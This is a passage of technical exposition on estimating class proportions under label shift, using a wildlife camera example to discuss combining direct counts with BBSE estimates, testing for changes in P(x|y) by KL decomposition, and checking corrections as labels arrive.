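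Vaz and colleagues combine a direct count with an estimate from source data, giving more weight to the one with the smaller expected error. In their experiments with 10 to 50 target labels, combining the two reduced the error by a factor of about √2 when their errors were similar. However, the expected error of the source-based estimate includes only sampling noise, so it leaves out any error from a broken label-shift assumption. If the agency has 300 labelled source pictures, half of them coyotes, and 50 labels from the drier site, the formula gives about 90 per cent of the weight to the source-based estimate (BBSE). The combined estimate is then roughly 30 per cent coyotes, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

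The agency should therefore compare the two estimates before combining them. Here they would typically differ by 22 points, almost three times the standard error of the difference, so 50 labels would usually be enough to detect the problem.

A test of P(x|y) itself is also possible with target labels. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure the difference between source and target by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which splits into two parts:

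KL(x,y) = KL(x|y) + KL(y)

One test estimates the total difference between the source and target sites and the part due to class proportions, then subtracts to find the part due to P(x|y). To estimate how large that last part could be by chance, the test shuffles the source and target tags among examples of the same class. If P(x|y) is the same at both sites, the shuffling makes no systematic difference.

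In experiments with 30,000 labelled images or reviews, the method correctly found no change in P(x|y) when only the class proportions changed. With datasets of about 3,100 images, it detected a change when the team mixed in handwritten digits from a second collection. But a change in P(x|y) may not affect the classifier, and with that many labels an agency could already estimate the proportions accurately by counting. The method also requires that anything found at the target site can occur at the source site, and a new background violates this requirement.

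Local error rates are most useful when the agency wants to follow one site over time, because a direct count describes only the period its sample came from. If backgrounds at the drier site stay the same from month to month, the agency can measure the rates of 0.6 and 0.05 once and use them with BBSE on each month's unlabelled pictures. Label shift then has to hold only between months at the same camera, though new scenery or a change of season can still break it.

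In some settings, labels keep arriving, as when a laboratory test later confirms or rules out a diagnosis. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses such labels to check a proposed correction as they come in. The check can show that the correction is consistent with the new labels, but it does not measure the size of the shift.
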